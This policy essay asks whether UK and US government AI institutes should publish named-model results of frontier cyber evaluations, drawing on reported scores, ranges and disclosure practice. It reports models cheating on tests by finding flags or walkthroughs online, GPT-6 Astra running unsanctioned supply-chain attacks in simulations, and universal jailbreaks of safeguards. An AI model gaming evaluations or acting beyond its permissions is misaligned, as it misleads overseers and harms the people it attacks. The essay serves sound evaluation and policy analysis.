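# Should government institutes publish model-specific results of frontier AI cyber evaluations?

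## What government institutes test, and what they have published

Government AI institutes test whether the most advanced AI models, usually called frontier models, can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. The two institutes that matter most for this subject are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can keep a result inside government, publish an aggregate result (which pools models or gives only the best score so far), or publish a model-specific result, which names the model. People who defend networks, buy software or write laws can use a named result, and conceivably so can an attacker.

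AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing but did not name the models. Since March 2026, AISI has published cyber results on named models about once a month, including models from both American and Chinese developers. The dispute, which at the end of 2025 seemed to be about whether to name models at all, has narrowed to which models to name, how soon, in what detail, and whether the developer should have a say.

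### The institutes and their tests

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), a policy statement from its first months, AISI called its work a "secondary check" and said it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and its 2024 publications carry that name.

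Most of the cyber results come from two kinds of test. The first is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle with a short string of text, the flag, hidden inside it. In an example from AISI (2024), the flag is in a file that the model can reach only after further work, such as writing a script to generate a QR code. A computer can grade the answer, since the flag is either right or wrong. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a human would need: technical non-expert, apprentice (one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten) and expert (ten or more).

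A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps into one attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take full control of the network. No defenders respond to the attack. AISI's estimate of how long the attack would take a human expert rose from 14 hours in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper of March 2026, to 20 hours a month later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

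The institutes often run these tests with safeguards off. If an ordinary customer asks a commercial model to write code that exploits a flaw in a web browser, a filter may well block the request. AISI's *Incident Report* on a test that went wrong in July 2026 explains that developers trust the institute to disable such filters so that it can measure the most a model can do. The score therefore reflects the underlying model rather than the product on sale. This distinction nearly disappears for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a few tasks, the testers simply asked again until it complied.

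### Colours, then names: 2024

Under the February 2024 statement, AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. This commits AISI to very little, because the statement includes no rule for choosing the portion and no position on naming models.

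AISI published its first technical results three months later, on five models it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It gave them 83 public capture-the-flag tasks written for high-school students, 12 written for university students and 10 private ones. The best models solved more than half of the school-level tasks but mostly failed the university-level ones. They did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones, which suggests they had not just memorised published solutions.

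Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model, so the pseudonyms hid the names only from outsiders. All five models were already in public use, so the colour names did not protect any unreleased product. Tech.eu, in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, pointed out that outsiders did not know the names or whether AISI had tested the latest versions, and quoted the BBC's technology editor doubting that OpenAI's GPT-4o was among them. The results were still more useful to readers than an average, because readers could follow one model from test to test. Green, for example, finished fewer than 10% of the short software tasks and complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions without any attempt to trick it. In its *Fourth progress report*, published the same day, AISI said it had already tested one frontier model before release, but did not name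 it.

The British and American institutes began publishing results for named models in November 2024. They had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and they published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* four weeks after the release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December, after that model's release on 5 December. In both cases the developer saw the findings before release. The level of detail was a long way from the confidentiality of February. The full technical report on Claude, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), runs to more than 40 pages, and one appendix includes the prompt that the American testers gave to their automated grader. The British institute published its cyber findings on both models but withheld its biology findings on both.

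Both reports set the new model against named rivals. The cyber scores were these:

| Model tested | US institute: all 40 public tasks | UK institute: apprentice-level tasks, from a suite of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best rival 35%) | 36% (best rival 29%) |
| o1 | 45% (best rival 35%) | 36% (best rival 46%) |

In each row, the two institutes disagree about whether the new model was ahead. Some of this disagreement is noise. On a set of 40 tasks, 32.5% and 35% differ by one task, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

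The December comparison in the UK column used the same four older models that had appeared in November. None of them scored above 36% at apprentice level in November, but the best scored 46% in December. The most likely explanation is that the testers had changed something in the set-up, such as the software through which the models act. A score published under a model's name therefore also depends on the tools and prompts that the testers gave the model, so comparing scores across reports can easily mislead.

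AISI did not keep up this pace of publishing results for named models. In an article written after AISI changed its name, Raconteur, a business magazine, still listed only o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as models with published AISI performance tests.

### The Trends Report of December 2025

By late 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems. It acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared the results within government and with AI companies. The Trends Report was meant to make more of this information public. In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government said it was publishing to provide transparency, improve public understanding and cut through hype.

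AISI published its cyber findings without naming the models. The best models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by late 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

A second measure was task length. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length went from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months, which works out at nearly a threefold increase every year. The estimate aged quickly. By February 2026 AISI's internal figure was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, this time for tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. The public learned of the new figure in May, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

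AISI wrote that it did not intend the Trends Report to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and it added in an appendix that it labels no models or companies. The figures keep to this in different ways:

- The charts of success by difficulty and of task length follow the frontier as a whole, and their captions identify no model.
- One chart concerns scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. It shows a gain of nearly ten percentage points after two weeks of tuning, for what AISI calls only "a leading AI model".
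- A chart on safeguards against biological misuse compares a Model A with a Model B, which took about 40 times as much expert effort to break.
- The cyber-range chart has one row per model, for the first three of nine flags. Here a reader can see how far apart the systems were, though not which system was which.

No caption in the report names a model whose capabilities AISI tested.

The chart that most people will have seen shows success by difficulty. It has a line for each of the four difficulty levels, and each line shows the highest score that any model had reached by a given date. If three models released in January, April and July scored 20%, 50% and 35%, the line would rise to 50% in April and stay there, and the July model's score would not appear.

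A line like this shows that frontier capability advanced, roughly when, and at what level of difficulty. That may be most of what a minister or a bank needs to know when deciding how urgently to improve defences. But the line doesn't show which model set the record, how far behind the runner-up was, or whether anyone can download the record-holder. It also doesn't help a company that wants to know about the particular model its staff use.

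Even the 50% figure is ambiguous, because AISI normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the success rates across tasks. A model would score 50% if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the others, or if it solved every task on about half of its attempts. The second model is probably more useful to an attacker, who can try again after a failure.

The results are also subject to sampling error, which AISI calculates by dividing the spread of success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. The 70-task selection that AISI described in July 2026 had only 25 apprentice-level tasks and 8 expert-level tasks. With 25 tasks, the standard error on an average success rate of 50% could be as large as ten percentage points.

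Besides model names, the Trends Report omitted AISI's own measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber ability. It instead gave a range of four to eight months, which AISI took from outside data on general abilities. AISI's internal cyber tests of open-weight models in 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. This aggregate figure identifies no models and bears directly on how long defenders have to prepare. AISI published it in July 2026.

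### A minister's refusal, and the named results of 2026

On 2 January 2026, a parliamentarian asked AISI's parent department whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, replied on 14 January that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow. The website Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces the exchange under the heading *Artificial Intelligence*.

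This refusal goes further than withholding scores. If outsiders do not know which models AISI has tested, they cannot interpret its silence about any one model. AISI may never have had access to it, or may have found something alarming. The government was also refusing to disclose information that AISI had already made public for at least one company, Anthropic. On 26 November 2025, AISI announced on its blog the results of alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as its users intend) on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

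Two months after the minister's answer, AISI began its run of cyber publications on named models:

- **March 2026:** seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, on two cyber ranges, in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.
- **13 April:** Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges.
- **30 April:** OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to the results that day under AISI's own title, *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*.
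- **May:** GPT-5.5 again and a newer version of Mythos Preview, in AISI's update on task length.
- **July:** the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in AISI's comparison with closed models.
- **21 July:** five OpenAI and Anthropic models that cheated in cyber tests, a finding that The Decoder covered in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.
- **23 July:** Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appeared a week after the model's release and shortly before the planned release of its weights.
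- **Summer, after 28 July:** Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's account of agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test.
- **28 September:** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations.
- **1 December:** GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's hardest cyber range, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

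## What model-specific results tell readers that trends do not

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous. It gave access to roughly 50 companies and set up Project Glasswing, a programme costing over $100 million in which companies used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that some critics thought the restrictions were exaggerated or a publicity move. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right, because Anthropic both made the claim about the model's danger and decided who could test it.

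### An outside check on Anthropic

AISI published its own results six days after the announcement. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos did not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

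AISI concluded that Mythos could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These findings supported the core of Anthropic's claim but also limited it. If AISI had announced only that an unnamed model had finished the institute's 32-step range, defenders would have had much the same warning, but nobody could have used the result to judge what Anthropic said about Mythos.

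Sceptics still pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that OpenAI had launched it without any catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The benchmarks included AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and both ranges. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

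AISI's ranges were among the four sets of tests that contributed most to Mythos's lead. Another of the four was Anthropic's own benchmark, so it mattered that some of the evidence came from a body with no product to sell.

The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI thought the evidence was much less clear on finding unknown flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, received one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. The review therefore established that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but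 left open whether it was also a large advance in finding them.

Epoch AI could include AISI's tests only because AISI had published scores for each model. Epoch AI read many of these scores off AISI's charts. It had to leave out a later Mythos result on Cooling Tower because AISI had published the number of completed attacks but not the average number of steps.

### GPT-5.5 and a second version of Mythos

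GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April. Its average score on expert-level tasks was 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts (AISI's May update gives 3 of 10). AISI took these results as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

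A chart that tracks the best score so far, like those in the Trends Report, would not have shown this development, because AISI had already published 73% for Mythos and the new score was 71.4%. Yet a second company with such a model changes how long a government should expect defenders to have to prepare. If only Anthropic could build one, its restrictions might give defenders many months. They could not count on that with a rival reaching a similar level within weeks.

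It is not clear why Mythos's score fell from 73% to 68.6% between the two publications. A newer version of the model probably does not explain the drop, because AISI found the newer version stronger. AISI may have changed the tasks or the set-up, or just run the tests again. All four scores in the GPT-5.5 comparison match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 had 75 successes and Mythos 72, and the earlier 73% would be 77. Two rounds of 105 attempts could easily differ by five successes through chance alone. GPT-5.5's lead of three could also be chance, so it does not show that GPT-5.5 was the better model.

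In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Anthropic had given this version to its partners, whose access Epoch AI dates to 7 April. The first scores AISI published under the name Mythos Preview, on 13 April, were therefore for a weaker model than the one the partners already had.

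Epoch AI traces part of the dispute to this confusion. Some people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were looking at results for the early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Readers therefore need to know which version of a model AISI tested, as well as the model's name, and whether anyone outside the company is using that version.

### Zero Energy

By May, AISI's older tests were becoming too easy. Six tasks in its suite would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. It spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December.

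Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one and added protections that real companies use, such as software that watches each machine for malicious activity and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. AISI told it to take control of the research division's Windows computers and gave it no further guidance.

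| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompts.

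Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

The models also had an advantage that AISI had not intended. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, they started like an attacker who already has a foothold but no login. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well inside the simulation. This may have helped too, since the models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

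The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can go from a foothold to control of a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, had come to a more cautious view of GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The router and the missing protection could explain the difference from AISI's results, or AISI may have given the model more time. Readers would not know that the two evaluators reached different results on the same model if either had withheld its name.

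### What defenders, policymakers and buyers gain

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy the same day in a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC also warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, though none of its advice was new, only more urgent.

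This advice would have made just as much sense if AISI had withheld the names. The names help defenders with the narrower question of who can use the model. GPT-6.2 Astra runs on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for vetted security users. A security team can infer that criminals must defeat OpenAI's safeguards or obtain that access, and that the team itself might apply to try the same model on its own network. The same score would have been far more alarming if the first model to solve Zero Energy had been open-weight.

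Policymakers can use named results to check how companies rate their own models. In OpenAI's safety policy, the top risk level for cyber abilities is Critical. One way for a model to reach it is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, and before releasing Astra it wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level. AISI concluded that its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Here the outside check agreed with the company. A disagreement would have been even more useful, and an aggregate result could not have revealed it.

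Policymakers hardly need model names to judge the pace of progress, however. In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for task length, and leaving out any single model moves that estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Buyers gain the most from named results, but AISI's scores give them only some of the information they need. The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview itself and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. But when XBOW accounted for price, it found that giving a GPT-5.5-based agent more time was often as good or better, and cheaper. AISI's figures for Zero Energy now allow a similar comparison between the two Astra models, which have the same success rates at different costs.

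A buyer may also want to know what a model does without permission. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations. It created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A company that lets a model write and publish code needs that figure for the model it uses, because an average across several models could be badly wrong for that model.

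### Whether named scores mislead

One objection is that readers will misinterpret these scores. AISI ran the tests with safeguards off and no human defenders, and usually ran each range only about ten times.

Scores measured with a model's safeguards off are still relevant to the public, even though most users will never see the behaviour they measure, because safeguards can fail. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. According to dig.watch, OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked. A score with safeguards off shows roughly what an attacker gains from such a jailbreak.

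The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. Staff at a real company might notice the attack and stop it, whereas a model in a range is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Real networks also tend to be larger and messier than Zero Energy, which gives an attacker more ways in. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' abilities, because better tools or a bigger budget could only help. It would be wrong for success rates, since a model that succeeds every time in a simulation without defenders could succeed much less often against a company with a good security team.

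If a model solves a range in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate (the share it would solve over a very large number of attempts) may be well above or below 30%. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate this small-sample uncertainty. It is centered on the success rate after adding 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures to the record. Three successes in ten become 4.92 in 13.84, or 36%, and the interval extends about 25 percentage points on either side. For a model that succeeds every time, the lower end is the number of attempts divided by that number plus 3.84, so 12 of 12 gives 12/15.84, or 76%.

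| Model and range | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (early version), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The improvement from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos is not convincing by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The case that the newer version was better also depends on Cooling Tower and the other benchmarks that Epoch AI collected. The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos, which also scored 3 and 6. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is somewhat firmer, because the averages of 22 and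 16 steps draw on every run, not only the three that finished.

The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the probability that it would account for all three failures in the two models' 15 combined attempts would be 1 in 455. All three models also attacked the same range with the same missing defenders, so those weaknesses cannot easily explain why two succeeded and one failed. Nobody can calculate how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than Mythos, because the two models attacked different ranges and AISI says it cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is.

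Small samples matter less when the question is whether an attack is possible, since a single success proves that it is. They also matter less if the attacker can try again. The bottom of the interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is a success rate of 11%. Even at that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 44% chance of at least one success, provided that nobody noticed the failures.

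Aggregate results come from the same tests as model-specific results, with safeguards off and no defenders present. A chart of the best score so far also tends to overstate ability, because it selects lucky results. If two models each had a true success rate of 30% and each made ten attempts, the better of their two scores would average 38%. Withholding the models' names would fix none of these problems and would make them harder for readers to spot.

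AISI's caveats answer most of the objection for anyone who reads them. Its posts disclose that safeguards were disabled, defenders were absent and a router was misconfigured, although the April and May posts gave completion rates without intervals. People who see only the news do not always learn of these caveats. The headline of Constantin's story on Zero Energy gives the time as five hours, which was the fastest run, while the median run took about three times as long. Some coverage also compared those five hours with five months of human work, as Thesis9 points out, although AISI's staff had spent the five months building the network, not attacking it.

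## Which details could help attackers or spoil the tests

An institute that names a model still has to decide what else to publish. A report on a cyber evaluation has at least six layers of detail, from the fact that the test took place to the details of real software flaws the model found. The institute can release or withhold each layer separately, and some are far more dangerous to publish than others.

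*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom calls the danger from specific details, such as the blueprint for a bomb, a data hazard. An idea hazard needs no details, because just knowing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially effective option among many, even if all are already public. Bostrom lists these harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so a result can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing.

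| Layer | Who could misuse it, and how | What the public loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of the test | Spies could target the institute to reach an unreleased model | Any way to interpret the institute's silence |
| The score | Criminals could choose the most capable model | A check on the developer's claims |
| The test conditions | Attackers could learn what budget and tools work best | The means to interpret or compare scores |
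| Tasks and transcripts | Attackers could copy working steps, and developers could train on the answers | An independent check that the model really solved the tasks |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Any user could get help that the developer meant to block | Knowledge of whether the safeguards work |
| Real software flaws | Anyone could attack systems that run the software, using any model or none | The chance to protect those systems |

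Test conditions are a borderline case. In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI wrote that the model kept getting further as its budget rose to 100 million tokens, and that it would probably improve beyond that. An attacker could conclude that a larger budget would get better results. But a reader who doesn't know the budget can't tell whether another model scored lower because it was less capable or because it had a smaller budget. AISI sometimes compromises by publishing the amount of effort but not the method. The Trends Report, for example, gave the gain from two weeks of work on a model's scaffolding but not the scaffolding's design.

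### Whether a score helps attackers choose a model

The best argument for withholding even a bare score is that attackers could use it to choose a model. This is called an attention hazard, and a ranking would add to it by saving them the work of comparing many models. The worry is greatest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can ban users or tighten the filters on a model it hosts.

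AISI's July comparison of open-weight and closed models could help criminals choose which model to use. AISI identified GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. It estimated that a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI also reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of the open-weight models.

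However, a criminal could find out most of this without AISI. At AISI's prices, ten full-length attempts with each of the two open-weight models would cost about $472, though the criminal would also need a practice network. Some tests are also public, such as Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which UK AISI and CAISI used in July. It contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A government's hackers could easily run such tests themselves. A published ranking would most help criminals who have the skill to use a model in an attack but lack the time or skill to compare several.

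If AISI had withheld its scores, attackers would have lost very little, because they could have read other rankings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its shorter tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compares two open-weight models by name and concludes that Kimi K3 is the more reliable cyber agent. Developers also publish similar information about their own models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), for example, covered OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber abilities before the model's broad release.

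Bostrom warns that repeating public information can add to the danger by making it more prominent, and a government ranking probably gets more attention than a private company's. But withholding results can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices that something is being hidden may infer that it is valuable.

Defenders need much of the same information. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months gives them a rough deadline. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, so if the gap had held, comparable open-weight models would have followed between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match those two jumps in capability. An institute can publish the gap without naming models, but a security team needs the names to test its network with the model that criminals are most likely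 to use, and the prices to estimate what the test would cost.

There appears to be no published evidence that a score, from a government institute or anyone else, has changed which models attackers use. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that criminals have got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. These are some of the best-known models, so the criminals may have chosen them because they already knew them.

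The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because such an effect would be hard to detect. Investigators would have to learn which model an attacker used, when the attacker switched to it, and why. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has a record of its use. Still, the added risk from publishing only a score looks small when other evaluators have already published the same ranking. It would be larger if an institute were the first to report that an obscure open-weight model was unusually good at hacking.

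### What coordinated disclosure can and cannot solve

Weaknesses in safeguards and flaws in real software are much more dangerous to publish, because an attacker can use them immediately. The standard practice in software security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes the details once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The public may learn that the flaw exists well before it learns how to exploit it. NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* recommends that organisations set up a dedicated email address or web form so that these reports reach the right people.

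Anthropic followed this approach when its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and announced it only when it released its full results.

The approach also suits jailbreaks of hosted models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

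AISI has less trouble reaching the largest developers. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its direct work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. When AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, the public learned that a universal jailbreak existed, and OpenAI got the chance to respond. AISI has also published research on attack methods, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique introduced in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

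Developers can't patch a model's capabilities the way they can patch a jailbreak. If a model can take over a weakly defended network, the network's owner has to improve its defences, and an institute can't secretly warn all the thousands of organisations in that position. Delaying publication of a capability score therefore helps only if someone uses the time, for instance if the institute first warns the operators of power grids and hospitals. Even a jailbreak can't be fully fixed in an open-weight model, because the developer's updates don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

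The cryptography announcement of 5 December 2026 is a closer comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these weaknesses are mathematical, fixing them requires moving to different standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. They told the US government first, then told the public that the weaknesses existed and what to do about them. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

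Publishing so little may well also lead people to overreact, because they know that a danger exists but not how large it is. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the government and the two companies issued statements to calm fears. A cyber score with its test conditions shows people roughly how large the danger is without giving attackers a method.

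### Contamination

Another reason to keep tasks secret, even if no attacker ever reads them, is that a test loses its value when its tasks or answers reach the models that take it. Evaluators call this contamination. It can happen when a developer trains a model on text that includes the answers, perhaps by accident, or when the model looks up the answers during the test.

CAISI has found models looking up answers online during its tests. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI used a language model to search the logs of past tests, with human reviewers confirming each successful case. One of the tests was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past hacking competitions. Contestants had posted walkthroughs of many of the tasks online. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by finding its walkthrough or flag online three times,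 and OpenAI's o3 once. In one case GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted what it found. CAISI found no such cases for the other models it checked, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

The counts are small, and the search may have missed some cases. CAISI also ran the models different numbers of times, so the counts can't be read as rates. But if a model tried each of the 40 tasks once and looked up three answers, its score would be 7.5 percentage points too high. In the American institute's 2024 tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its best rival were only one task in 40 apart.

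An evaluator can stop a model from looking up answers by cutting off internet access, although some tests need it. Training on the answers is harder to deal with, because the evaluator usually can't see the training data and can't remove anything from a finished model. Some evaluators add a distinctive piece of text, called a "canary string", to their published tasks to help people detect those tasks in training data. But a developer could still use the published tasks to generate new ones and train on those.

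AISI's private tasks are less exposed, though models do try to cheat on them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists searching the internet for solutions among the common methods. According to The Decoder, the share of attempts involving any kind of cheating ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Searches for solutions would presumably succeed more often if AISI put its tasks and solutions online.

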